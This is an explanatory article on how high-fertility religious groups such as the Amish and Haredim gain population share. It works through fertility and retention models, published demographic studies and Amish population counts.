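# High-Fertility Religious Groups and Slow Shifts in Who Controls a Society's Future

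## How a group's share of a population grows, and who the Amish and Haredim are

Some religious groups make up a larger share of the population with every generation because their members have more children than other people do and most of those children stay in the group. The best-documented cases are the Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose largest community lives in Israel. Demographers use the term "differential fertility" for a lasting difference between groups in the average number of children per woman.

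A group with a higher birth rate than the rest of the population can become the majority if the gap lasts long enough and enough of its children stay in the group. This is puzzling because it doesn't require the violence, seizure of property or restrictions on voting that usually explain how one group comes to dominate a society. The rest of the population doesn't even have to shrink. People who study long-run influence took an interest in the Amish and the Haredim because births and upbringing alone might decide who runs a society, and because censuses and surveys record the process. Some of them also treat it as a model for other things that compound, such as invested wealth.

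### Measures of births and staying

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have, on average, if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the rate recorded for each age in a single year. If one in ten women at each age from 25 to 44 gives birth that year, and no other women do, the rate is 20 × 0.1, or 2.

The total fertility rate is based on a single year rather than on women's whole lives, so demographers also use the completed cohort fertility rate, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. If 1,000 such women had 1,900 children, the rate is 1.9. The two measures can differ widely. Saloni Dattani's *Why the total fertility rate doesn’t necessarily tell us the number of births* (Our World in Data, 2025) describes an invented population in which women have two children on average,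 but half of those planning a birth in 2023 put it off by a year (except the oldest, who cannot wait). The total fertility rate falls to 1.1 in 2023 and jumps to 2.9 in 2024, while completed fertility stays at 2.0.

Completed fertility is the measure that matters for growth across generations, but for women born in 1990 it will not be final until about 2045. Most published figures for high-fertility groups are therefore total fertility rates, in which a dip or rise lasting a few years may reflect only a change in when women have children.

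Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation just replaces itself. It is a little above two children per woman because slightly fewer girls than boys are born and some girls die before they can have children. If 48.8% of births are girls and 97.6% of girls live through the ages at which women have children, replacement is 1 ÷ (0.488 × 0.976), or 2.1. That number holds only where few children and young women die. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, put the world figure at 2.96 for the early 1950s and 2.29 for 2010–2015, when it was about 2.7 in Chad and Nigeria. Large families therefore led to much less growth when many children died young. A group with six children per woman grows as fast as it does today partly because modern medicine keeps nearly all of those children alive.

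Births add to a religious group only if the children remain in it. The retention rate is the share of people raised in a group who belong to it as adults, and the defection rate is the share who have left. If 80 of 100 children stay, the retention rate is 80% and the defection rate is 20%.

The net growth factor is the number of children per adult multiplied by the retention rate. It gives the size of a group's next generation relative to this one if nobody joins. Six children per woman is about three per adult, since each child has two parents, so with 80% retention the factor is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. Dividing children per woman by 2.1 instead of 2 would allow for early deaths and the surplus of boys, but this correction cancels out when comparing the group with outsiders if mortality is similar in both. Ignoring joiners makes little difference for the Amish. A few outsiders have joined, but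 Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) attributes the growth almost entirely to children from within the community.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose for now that nobody leaves or joins. The useful quantity is then the ratio of group members to everyone else, which is 1 to 99 for a group with 1% of the population. Each generation multiplies this ratio by a fixed number, the group's growth factor divided by everyone else's:

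new ratio = old ratio × (group's growth factor ÷ everyone else's growth factor)

In a hypothetical society, the present generation has 1,000 group members and 99,000 other people. Women in the group have four children each, and other women have two. The growth factors are 2 and 1, so the ratio of group members to others doubles every generation.

| Generation | Group | Everyone else | Group's share |
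|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99,000 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 99,000 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 99,000 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 99,000 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 99,000 | 39.3% |
| 7 | 128,000 | 99,000 | 56.4% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 99,000 | 72.1% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 99,000 | 91.2% |

The group reaches 5% of the population after 2.4 generations, 20% after 4.6 and 50% after 6.6. With 30 years to a generation, that is about 70, 140 and 200 years. The share follows an S-curve. It gains one percentage point in the first generation and 17 in the seventh, then grows more slowly as outsiders become a smaller share of the population. The group's behaviour doesn't change along the way, so the rate that later produces a majority is the same in the first thirty years, when the group is still a tiny minority.

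A group's starting size matters much less than the ratio of growth factors. At a ratio of 2, a group that began at 0.1% instead of 1% would be only 3.3 generations behind, about a century. At a ratio of 3 (six children against two), a group would grow from 1% to half the population in 4.2 generations. At 1.5 this would take 11.3 generations, and at 1.2 it would take 25, which is longer than most religious denominations have existed.

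The formula uses only the ratio, so a group can also gain share without growing. If its women have 2.1 children and other women have 1.4, the group holds its numbers steady while the rest of society shrinks by a third each generation. The ratio is 1.5, the same as for three children against two. Falling birth rates among the majority therefore raise a high-fertility minority's share as much as larger families of its own would.

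The same calculation works with annual growth rates. If two populations grow at steady rates, the ratio of the faster-growing population to the other grows at the difference between those rates. The course notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* use an example from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, in which the United States in 1970 has 200 million people growing at 0.75% a year and Mexico has 50 million growing at 3.5%. After fifty years at these rates, the United States would have 291 million people and Mexico 288 million, so Mexico's share of the combined population would rise from 20% to just under half. The combined total would be 579 million, whereas a forecaster who treated the two countries as one population growing at its initial average of 1.3% would have expected 479 million.

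That missing 100 million illustrates a general result of Keyfitz's. When each part of a population grows at its own constant rate, the growth rate of the whole rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' rates. In the long run, the whole grows about as fast as its fastest-growing part. A small group's high birth rate barely moves the national average, so this can go unnoticed for a long time.

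None of this is a forecast. Mexico's growth did not stay at 3.5%, and the course notes list interaction between subpopulations and an "illusion of precision" among the hazards of projecting groups separately. The largest omission is defection. People who leave shrink the group and enlarge the rest of the population, and if enough leave, the group's share can stop rising well short of a majority.

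### Early marriage and a young population

A growth factor applies once per generation, so the length of a generation matters too. Compare two groups with three children per woman, one in which the average mother is 25 at a birth and one in which she is 30. Over 150 years the younger-parenting group passes through six generations and multiplies by 1.5 six times, to 11.4 times its starting size. The other passes through five and reaches 7.6 times. Family sizes are identical, yet the younger group has gained by half on the older one. (In a shrinking population the effect runs the other way, and shorter generations speed up the decline.)

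Early marriage also gives women a couple more years in which to have children, and this second effect seems to be the important one for the Amish. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) found in *Amish fertility in the United States* that Amish birth rates peak between the ages of 20 and 29, with teenage births below the American average. But Amish women keep having children through their thirties and often into their forties. The paper's survey counts imply that Amish mothers are on average about 31 when they give birth, close to the 30 that Our World in Data uses as the rough historical average for Sweden. So Amish generations are not especially short, but women have more children because they start early and continue until late.

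A group that has grown quickly is also young, so it can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls to replacement level. For example, a group that has doubled every generation might have 400 people under 30, 200 aged 30 to 59 and 100 aged 60 to 89. If its fertility dropped overnight to replacement level, the 400 young people would still grow up and have 400 children. The group would grow from 700 to 1,000 in thirty years, then level off at 1,200 after another thirty. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, calls this effect by its standard name, momentum, and credits the mathematician Alfred Lotka with the theory behind it.

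Because the group is young, its share of the population also differs by age. If the same 700 people, before the drop in fertility, lived alongside a stationary population with 1,000 in each age band, they would be 19% of everyone, but 29% of those under 30 and only 9% of those over 60. A group like this makes up a larger share of schoolchildren than of voters, and its share of today's children roughly indicates its later share of adults, provided the children stay in the group.

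### The Amish

The Amish come out of the Anabaptist movement, which began in 1525 during the Protestant Reformation. Anabaptists rejected infant baptism and held that people should choose baptism as adults. State churches had already baptised them as babies, so their opponents called them Anabaptists, meaning "rebaptisers". As many as 2,500 were executed in the movement's first century, according to Elizabethtown College's *Anabaptists*, and the persecution strengthened their belief that the true church would always be a minority. In 1693 Jakob Ammann led a group in Switzerland and Alsace out of the wider movement, and the Amish take their name from him. Today they live mostly in rural parts of the United States, travel by horse and buggy, and speak a German dialect, Pennsylvania Dutch, at home. Many of their churches restrict telephones, but Stone and colleagues note that the Amish take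 part in much of the market economy and use modern health care.

Children of Amish parents become church members only if they choose to be baptised, usually between 18 and 22, and vow to uphold the Ordnung, the church's code of conduct, for life. Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals* calls this choice "the big decision for Amish youth". They first go through Rumspringa, a period of looser supervision in which some drive cars and go to bars while many others meet to play volleyball and sing hymns. They are free to choose, though Elizabethtown College adds that most of Amish life steers them towards joining. A baptised member who breaks the vow faces excommunication and shunning, under which other members may not accept rides or goods from the offender or eat at the same table. Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* explains that people who leave before baptism face no such penalty,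 and that those who leave afterwards can return if they confess and change their ways. Some Amish groups shun much more strictly than others.

### The Haredim

The Haredim are the strictest part of Orthodox Judaism. They emerged as a distinct group in nineteenth-century Europe, when traditionalist rabbis resisted the secular education and religious reform that many other Jews adopted. The Hebrew name means those who tremble before God, and some Haredim dislike the English label "ultra-Orthodox". They have no single leadership. The Hasidim, whose movement began in eighteenth-century Ukraine, follow hereditary leaders known as rebbes. The so-called Lithuanian stream centres on academies for the study of the Talmud, and Sephardic Haredim trace their descent to the Jews of Spain, North Africa and the Middle East. Distinctive dress, separate schools and early marriage keep all these streams apart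 from the wider society, and in Israel many men study religious texts full time for years after they marry. Most Haredim live in dense city neighbourhoods, so their growth does not depend on new farmland, as Amish growth traditionally has. A person belongs by keeping the religious law as the community understands it, sending children to its schools and living among its members, and no vow is required. People leave by giving these things up, all at once or over years, and may become secular or only move to a milder form of Orthodoxy. Some Jews from less observant homes also join.

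This makes retention harder to measure for the Haredim than for the Amish. A researcher studying an Amish settlement can count how many grown children have been baptized. For the Haredim, the researcher has to choose a marker, such as the type of school a person attended or the label they pick in a survey. A man who grew up Haredi and now belongs to a modern Orthodox synagogue has left by one marker but may still count as Haredi by another.

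## Mathematical models of births, retention and defection

In the doubling example, every child stayed in the group. Allowing for defection requires only one more number, the retention rate. With it, we can calculate where a group's share will stop rising and explain why some groups shrink despite having more children than everyone else.

### The two-type model

Divide a population into a high-fertility group and everyone else. Adults in the group have F_H children each, and other adults have F_L. These are children per adult, so five children per woman is an F_H of 2.5. A fraction p of the group's children stay in it as adults. The others leave and have families of the size usual outside, and no outsiders join. If there are now H members and L outsiders, then:

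members in the next generation = p × F_H × H

outsiders in the next generation = F_L × L + (1 − p) × F_H × H

The product p × F_H is the group's net growth factor. While the group is small, its leavers make almost no difference to the outside population, which grows or shrinks by a factor of about F_L. The group's share therefore rises only if p × F_H is greater than F_L. Dividing both sides by F_H gives the break-even retention:

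break-even retention = F_L ÷ F_H

A group whose members have twice as many children as other people must keep more than half of those children to grow as a share of the population. Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) describes this as a race between a minority's births and the majority's ability to assimilate its members.

As the group grows, its leavers become a noticeable addition to the outside population and push up the outsiders' growth rate. The share stops rising when both sides grow at the same rate. Outsiders grow by a factor of F_L + (1 − p) × F_H × (H ÷ L), and setting this equal to p × F_H and solving for the group's share gives:

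long-run share = (p × F_H − F_L) ÷ (F_H − F_L)

The formula is easier to read after dividing top and bottom by F_H. Writing b for break-even retention, it becomes (p − b) ÷ (1 − b), which measures how far the group's retention has got along the way from break-even to 100%. A group at the halfway point ends up with half the population. Even with enormous families, which bring b close to zero, the long-run share can't exceed the retention rate. (If p is 1 the model reduces to what biologists call replicator dynamics, which some writers apply to the spread of values in general.)

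### Two worked cases

Suppose that women in the group have five children and other women have 1.6, so that F_H is 2.5 and F_L is 0.8, and that the group keeps 85% of its children, which is near the figures researchers report for the Amish. Break-even retention is 0.8 ÷ 2.5, or 32%. The long-run share is (2.125 − 0.8) ÷ 1.7, or about 78%. Starting from 1% of a population of 100,000:

| Generation | Members | Outsiders | Group's share | Outsiders who descend from leavers |
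|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2,125 | 79,575 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4,516 | 64,457 | 6.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 9,596 | 53,259 | 15.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 20,391 | 46,205 | 30.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 43,331 | 44,611 | 49.3% | 27% |
| 6 | 92,078 | 51,938 | 63.9% | 50% |
| 7 | 195,665 | 76,079 | 72.0% | 73% |
| 8 | 415,788 | 134,238 | 75.6% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,877,541 | 541,979 | 77.6% | 98% |

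With perfect retention, the group would have reached half the population after four generations. Losing 15% of its children each generation delays this only to about the fifth. Defection also limits the share the group can ever reach, and it changes who the outsiders are. By the tenth generation, nearly everyone outside the group has an ancestor who left it, because the original outsiders have been shrinking by a fifth each generation. Whether this counts as the group taking over the society depends a lot on what leavers keep from their upbringing. The two-type model assumes that their upbringing has no effect on how many children they have.

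Now suppose that women in the group have 2.5 children, other women still have 1.6, and retention is 65%. F_H is 1.25, so break-even retention is 64%, and the long-run share is (0.8125 − 0.8) ÷ 0.45, or just under 3%. A group that starts at 1% grows to 1.01% after one generation, while one that starts at 10% falls to 9.6% and keeps falling. The share moves slowly towards its long-run value, taking about 45 generations to close half of the remaining gap, because the group's net growth factor is almost the same as the outsiders'.

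The first case is less sensitive to the exact retention rate than the second. In the first, any rate above 66% eventually produces a majority, so a researcher who measured 85% when the true rate was 75% would still get the main result right. In the second, raising retention from 65% to 70% increases the group's long-run share from 3% to 17%, and lowering it to 63% makes the group disappear. So for religious groups whose families are only somewhat larger than average, a survey error of a few points in retention can change the forecast from growth to extinction.

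F_H, F_L and p are constants in this model. The published models differ mostly on which of them would really change over several generations, and in response to what.

### Share and total size

People often conflate a group's share of a population with the size of that population. Some people also use the argument that high-fertility groups will eventually take over to claim that world population can't decline for long. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) use a version of the two-type model to argue against this claim about population size.

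These models count daughters per woman, so a rate of 1 is replacement. Low-fertility women average fewer than one daughter each, so their numbers fall unless enough women join them from the high-fertility type. The total population can therefore grow in the long run only if the high-fertility type grows. If nobody switches into that type, its growth requires p × F_H to be greater than 1, where F_H is the number of daughters per high-fertility woman and p is the share of those daughters who become high-fertility themselves. When p × F_H is less than 1, too few of the daughters go on to have large families, and both types eventually shrink even though high-fertility women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

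A group gains share when its net growth factor, p × F_H, exceeds F_L, which is easier when F_L is below 1. If a small group's factor lies between F_L and 1, its share grows while the total population shrinks. In the first worked case the factor is 2.125, and the total population falls by more than a third over three generations before the group's growth outweighs the outsiders' decline. In the second case the factor is 0.8125, so the total population never recovers.

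Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which people also join the high-fertility group. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. A high-fertility woman's daughter has an 80% chance of becoming high-fertility herself, while a low-fertility woman's daughter has a 25% chance. If the population starts with 10 high-fertility women and 90 low-fertility women, the high-fertility share rises from 10% to 64% in two generations, while the total falls from 100 women to 29. The share settles near 75%, and the population then keeps shrinking by about 1.3% per generation.

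Joiners make growth easier to achieve. If q is the chance that a low-fertility woman's daughter is also low-fertility, the high-fertility type's own factor, p × F_H, now has to pass a lower threshold:

[1 − F_H × F_L + F_L × (F_H − 1) × q] ÷ (1 − F_L)

In the example, the factor is 0.96, below the threshold of 0.975. The population would grow if 82% of high-fertility women's daughters, instead of 80%, had high fertility too. With joiners, there is also no break-even retention rate below which the high-fertility type dies out, because low-fertility families keep supplying new members. This is a reason to treat the Amish, who gain almost nobody from outside, differently from a group with a steady flow of converts.

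A survey of this shrinking population would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. Arenberg and colleagues point out that other researchers have taken such correlations as evidence of future growth, when a correlation is compatible with growth or decline. They also find decline in other versions of the model, including some in which a daughter's chance of taking after her mother depends on how common each type is.

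They also object on empirical grounds that F_H itself may fall. Using surveys from 48 countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births, they compared how many children women had by age 30, from women born in the early 1950s to those born in the late 1980s. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they examined, divided by region, urban or rural residence, religion (Muslim or not) and whether they had any education. Later childbearing could explain some of the decline by age 30, but they report the same trend at later ages for the cohorts old enough to check.

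This is good evidence about large, loosely defined populations, but weaker evidence about the Amish or the Haredim. A woman can depart from the family size typical of rural south Indian women with some schooling without breaking a vow or leaving a community, and none of the 16 groups runs its own schools to keep its members apart. The same limitation applies to the American figures that Arenberg and colleagues cite, in which completed fertility was about 20% lower for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the nonreligious.

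Parallel declines like this also leave the ratio F_L ÷ F_H unchanged. If both groups' fertility falls by a fifth, break-even retention and the long-run share stay the same. The decline can make a growing population shrink without changing which group is the majority.

### Heritable fertility

Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about population size, without dividing people into groups. They argue that fertility should drift upwards because women from large families tend to have more children themselves, partly for genetic reasons, and children from large families are by definition overrepresented in the next generation.

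Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. Collins and Page argue that natural selection did not remove genes for having few children because those genes had little effect before people could limit their families. In a study of Danish twins that they cite, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Contraception and more choice in how to live allowed differences in temperament to affect how many children people had. Recent estimates of heritability mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

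They apply the equation that animal breeders use to predict the effects of selection:

change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size seen by children − average family size of women)

The two averages in the brackets differ because large families contain more children. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but every child lives in a family of four. Collins and Page had no measured distribution of family sizes for each country and future period, so they assumed a Poisson distribution, which results when births occur at random among women. With this distribution, the gap between the averages is always one child, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation in every country that has completed the shift to small families, whatever its starting level.

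They put this rule into the United Nations' projection method, replacing the assumption that fertility in such countries fluctuates around a long-run average. They projected world fertility of 2.21 children per woman in 2095–2100 instead of 1.82, and a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. The sharpest projected reversal was in Europe, where a long decline was followed by renewed growth, with a fertility rate of 2.46 instead of 1.83 and about 800 million people in 2100 instead of 660 million. The fertility gap was even wider in North America, at 2.67 compared with 1.85.

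The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* criticises the assumed distribution of family sizes. The distribution matters because the gap between the averages equals the variance of family size divided by its mean, and where many couples stop at two children, the variance is lower than the Poisson formula implies. In an invented population where 15% of women have no children, 20% have one, 40% have two, 18% have three and 7% have four, the gap is 0.67 of a child. Fertility would still rise, but by 0.2 children per generation instead of 0.3.

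A more serious problem is that nothing in the equation holds fertility down. Arenberg and colleagues point out that it has no term for how many children people want, and that it implies continuously rising fertility in rich countries, which did not happen over the previous half century. Heritability describes differences between people living in the same conditions, so it can stay at 0.3 while a change in those conditions lowers everyone's fertility. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could speed up or slow down the increase. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argues that anyone who predicts permanent decline has to explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates every generation. That seems a fair demand, but the observed trend is still downward, whether or not anyone can explain it.

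### How strongly family size passes from parents to children

The correlation is real but fairly weak in general populations. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early work on the British upper classes that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. At 0.21, a mother's family size accounts for about 4% of the variation in her daughters'. Collins and Page cite a more striking Danish figure, in which the 8.8% of a cohort with four or more siblings produced 15.1% of its births. But that cohort was born in 1968–69 and births were counted only to the end of 1994, when its members were 26 at most, so people from large families may simply have started having children earlier.

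The link between parents' and children's family size can also change over time. A French study, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, found that, after allowing for socioeconomic differences, the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier research in other rich countries had found that the link was stable or growing. A model that fixes heritability at one value for eighty years leaves out changes like the one that seems to have occurred in France.

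Vogl (2017), in *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, studied how the effect of each generation's makeup on average fertility can change direction as birth rates fall. Before the decline, more skilled parents have more children than less skilled parents, and their children are also more likely to be skilled. This increases the number of skilled people, so average fertility falls faster when they begin having small families. Once the skilled have fewer children than other people, their share of the next generation falls, which begins to hold average fertility up. According to Arenberg and colleagues, Vogl's later work with survey data found that this kind of transmission has historically had a small effect on average fertility.

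None of these figures measures transmission in an insular group. The correlation across Denmark or France could be 0.2 even if a community making up less than 1% of the population had 85% retention. Such high retention in a few small communities also gives no reason to expect the rest of society to follow Collins and Page's equation.

### New ways of having few children

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the fall in birth rates as the spread of new lifestyles. In the model, people inherit preferences from their parents but copy lifestyles from anyone around them. A population can have large families for centuries even if most of its members would prefer a life with few children, because no one around them lives that way. When such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among those inclined to it, and fertility drops. The people who don't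 find it attractive keep having large families and pass on their preferences.

Suppose that 90% of people adopt a new lifestyle and have 0.8 children per adult, while the other 10% resist it and have 1.5, and that all children share their parents' preference. The average starts at 0.87 and rises to 0.92 after one generation, 1.00 after two and 1.10 after three, as the resistant families become a larger share of the population. If another such lifestyle then appears and attracts 90% of those who resisted the first, the average falls to about 0.84 and the process starts again.

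In Kolk and colleagues' model, low fertility therefore persists only if new low-fertility lifestyles keep arriving. In a review of this research, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) writes that people have to invent these lifestyles faster than natural selection can remove the preference for small families, and that mass communication makes this easier.

The recovery depends on children reliably inheriting their parents' resistance. In Arenberg and colleagues' example, the population declines permanently even though no new lifestyles are invented, because a fifth of high-fertility women's daughters switch in every generation. They also observe that Kolk and colleagues' model allows the fertility of resistant people to be set at any level. If people who resist every new lifestyle still have only 0.95 children per adult, they will become the majority, but the population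 will still die out.

Copying is the part of this model that matters for an insular group. Separate schools, a separate language and restrictions on television or the internet all limit how many low-fertility lifestyles children see. If Kolk and colleagues are right about how such lifestyles spread, these measures protect the group's birth rate as well as its retention. They may also leave the group with no built-up resistance to those lifestyles. If its isolation ended, a community that had kept its large families by never meeting the alternatives could see family size fall quickly. A community that has lived beside a secular city for generations has already lost many of the people who would have chosen those alternatives.

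### What leavers take with them

In the two-type model, people who leave become identical to other outsiders. The economist Robert Rowthorn dropped this assumption in *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011). In his model, some people carry a genetic predisposition to religion, which makes them more likely than others to become or remain religious. Family size depends only on a person's religion, so the predisposition does not directly give anyone more children. It spreads because it tends to keep people in a culture where large families are normal.

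In the model, as *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* restates it, religious and nonreligious people marry only within their own group. Children inherit the gene by the usual rules and start with their parents' religion. Each of the four combinations of gene and belief has its own probability of switching. A carrier who leaves religion takes the gene into the secular population.

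This example assumes, for simplicity, that each child inherits from one parent, which Rowthorn did not assume. It uses the group from the first worked case, with an F_H of 2.5 and an F_L of 0.8 outside the group. Half of the members initially carry a predisposition, and the group keeps 90% of carriers' children and 75% of the rest. In the first generation, only 29% of those who leave are carriers. But inside the group, the number of carriers multiplies by 2.25 each generation and the number of noncarriers by 1.875. After ten generations, carriers are 86% of the group and about 65% of the secular people descended from it, even though carriers are less likely to leave than noncarriers.

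In Rowthorn's model, defection slows the spread of the predisposition and lowers the proportion of people who are religious at any one time, but the gene still eventually predominates if the fertility gap lasts and people mostly marry within their own group. Retention also gradually rises, from 82.5% to about 88% in the example, as the families least inclined to stay leave. Holding p fixed would therefore underestimate the group's long-run share.

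The model assumes that the gene exists, so how much weight to give its result depends on whether there is a stable predisposition of the right kind. The disposition towards "religion" found in twentieth-century surveys could easily be a disposition towards conformity, which would keep a child in an Amish district but make the same child secular in Stockholm. Ten generations is also three hundred years, a long time for any religion's birth rate to stay three times that of its neighbours.

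### Parents who respond to their surroundings

In the models so far, retention is either fixed or a product of genes. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) made it depend on what parents do. Parents in their model care about their children but judge a child's life by their own values, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". A devout parent will therefore spend time and money trying to raise a devout child, even if the child would be just as happy otherwise.

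If this effort works, the child takes on the parent's trait. If it fails, the child copies somebody from the population at large. With d as the chance that the parent's effort works and s as the share of the population that has the trait, the chance that the child ends up with it is:

d + (1 − d) × s

If parents have an 80% chance of passing on their trait directly (d = 0.8), a group that is 1% of the population keeps 80.2% of its children. A group that is half the population keeps 90% with the same effort, because many children whom the parents fail to persuade pick up the trait from others. Retention would therefore rise as a group grew if parents kept trying as hard, but in Bisin and Verdier's model they may try less. Parents in a small minority have the most reason to make an effort, since a child left to outside influences will almost certainly not adopt the trait, while majority parents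 can rely on the surrounding society to do much of the persuading. This is why minorities can survive in the model, and it is one explanation of why small religious communities spend so much on their own schools.

In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) model parents who choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their identity. They fitted the model to American and world data and simulated ten generations. Groups with high fertility and high retention became a larger share of the population and eventually made the total population grow. In the world simulation, Muslims became the largest religious tradition. Galiani and Sosa conclude that human extinction is unlikely even if fertility is below replacement in every country, because a country with below-replacement fertility overall can still contain a group well above replacement.

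The simpler two-type model also predicts the shift in shares. The growth in total population is more doubtful. Galiani and Sosa's simulated American population grew when they divided it by religion but shrank when they divided it by race. Some difference is legitimate, because religious groups differ more in fertility than racial groups do, and Keyfitz's result implies that a division that captures more of the real variation will show more future growth. But both calculations should start from the same national average fertility, and they don't. The calculation by race uses total fertility rates for 2023, nearly all below replacement. The one by religion uses completed fertility, including 3.4 children for Mormon women and 2.4 for Muslim women, which reflects births over the previous few decades, when birth rates were higher.

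The growth result therefore depends on high-fertility groups keeping something like their past advantage for ten generations. A later paper, *The Empathy Channel in Fertility* (Galiani and Sosa, 2026), gives a reason why the advantage might not last. It proposes that each birth makes other people want children more, so that a fall in birth rates causes further falls. Its main calibration attributes 13.4% of the fertility decline to this effect, with a range of 3% to 33%. If so, members of a high-fertility group who spend their days among childless colleagues would want fewer children than their parents did. A growing high-fertility group might also lead its neighbours to have more children, which would raise F_L and break-even retention and hold back the group's share.

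### Persistently low fertility

*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) relies more on the historical record than on a model of transmission. The world's average birth rate has fallen from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below two. Annual rates sometimes recover, particularly after governments introduce payments for parents, but such policies can change when women have children without much effect on how many they have. Geruso and Spears therefore look at completed families, which have not become large again where they have become small. They conclude that low fertility is likely to persist for a long time, though they acknowledge that future birth rates are uncertain.

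Geruso and Spears also looked at whether fertility is falling because more people have no children or because parents have fewer. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that childlessness explains only 38% of the fall in completed fertility in the rich countries they studied. It explains 6% of the difference between Indian districts with high fertility and those with below-replacement fertility. In many places, even the women who have children have too few to replace the population. This weakens one version of the takeover argument, in which a society divides into childless people, who leave no descendants, and parents, who keep having about as many children as before.

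In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes the worldwide decline in fertility to modern conditions that make childlessness easy and a third child more expensive. If he is right, a group's fertility should depend on how far its members live under those conditions. This helps explain why fertility in the Indian and American groups all moved together. It also suggests that a community that discourages higher education and careers for women, and shares the work of raising children, could remain an exception for as long as it can afford to.

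The lack of any rebound is weaker evidence against a takeover by a small group than it first appears. In the first worked case, the average number of children per woman across the whole population is 1.63 at the start, 1.69 a generation later and 1.82 after two generations. A rise of 0.06 in thirty years would not stand out from the ordinary changes in a country's birth rate, and a modest decline among the majority would cancel it. Yet the group makes up half of this population within about 150 years. Researchers can determine whether this is happening from the group's own fertility and retention, but not from national averages.

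If Geruso and Spears's pattern did extend to the group in that case, the group's share of the population would fall less sharply than the population's growth. Suppose its women had 2.5 children instead of five, with retention still at 85% and women outside the group still having 1.6 children. The group's long-run share would fall from 78% to 58%, still a majority, while the population's long-run growth would drop from 113% to 6% per generation. At two children per woman, the group's long-run share would be 25%, and the population would shrink by 15% per generation.

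## Counts and retention records of the Amish and Hutterites

The United States census doesn't ask about religion, so there is no official count of the Amish. Researchers instead use records the Amish keep about themselves and one government survey that asks what language people speak at home.

### How researchers count the Amish

The standard estimate of the Amish population comes from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. The center tracks church districts, which are congregations of roughly 20 to 40 households, using an almanac, letters from local correspondents in Amish newspapers, printed directories and informants. The count includes every Amish group that travels by horse and buggy, but it excludes related churches that allow cars. If a congregation began allowing cars, its members would therefore drop out of the total even if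 none had left the congregation.

The number of districts is only a rough measure of population, because when a district of 40 households splits in two, the number of districts doubles but the population stays the same. So Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, counted households, using the year-end reports that volunteers send to *The Diary*, a monthly for Old Order churches. From 673 pairs of consecutive yearly counts between 2009 and 2014, he calculated a doubling time of 20.5 years. Estimates for single years ranged from 18 to 25 years. He suspects that shrinking settlements are less likely to send in a report, which would make growth look faster than it is.

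His figures also show why a single settlement is a bad guide to the whole. At their current growth rates, settlements founded before 1980 would double in 35 years, and those founded since 2000 would double in 8. Much of this difference probably comes from families moving out of crowded old settlements to start new ones.

Directories are better for measuring fertility, because they list the birth and marriage dates of each household's members. Stone and colleagues used a database of 71 directories covering 54,731 households. Perhaps 10% of the Amish, including many of the strictest groups, appear in no directory. Directories also come out in different years, so adding their counts does not give the population on any one date.

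The government survey is the American Community Survey, which samples about 3 million people a year. Most people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home are Amish, but some have left the church or belong to related groups, and some Amish report their language as "German" or "Dutch" and are counted in another category. Stone and colleagues also tried narrower definitions that pick out the more conservative families, such as Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who live on a farm and have no phone. The survey and the directories miss different people, yet both give just over six children per woman, so that figure is probably about right.

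### Testing the 20-year doubling time

The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, about 10,245 more than a year earlier. It reports an average of five or more children per family and retention of 85% or more, and says the population doubles about every 20 years. Readers can check that doubling time against the center's own totals, including those in *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025).

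| Period | Population at start | Population at end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2017 | 177,910 | 318,390 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2017–2024 | 318,390 | 400,910 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2024–2025 | 400,910 | 410,955 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 2025–2026 | 410,955 | 421,200 | 2.5% | 28 years |
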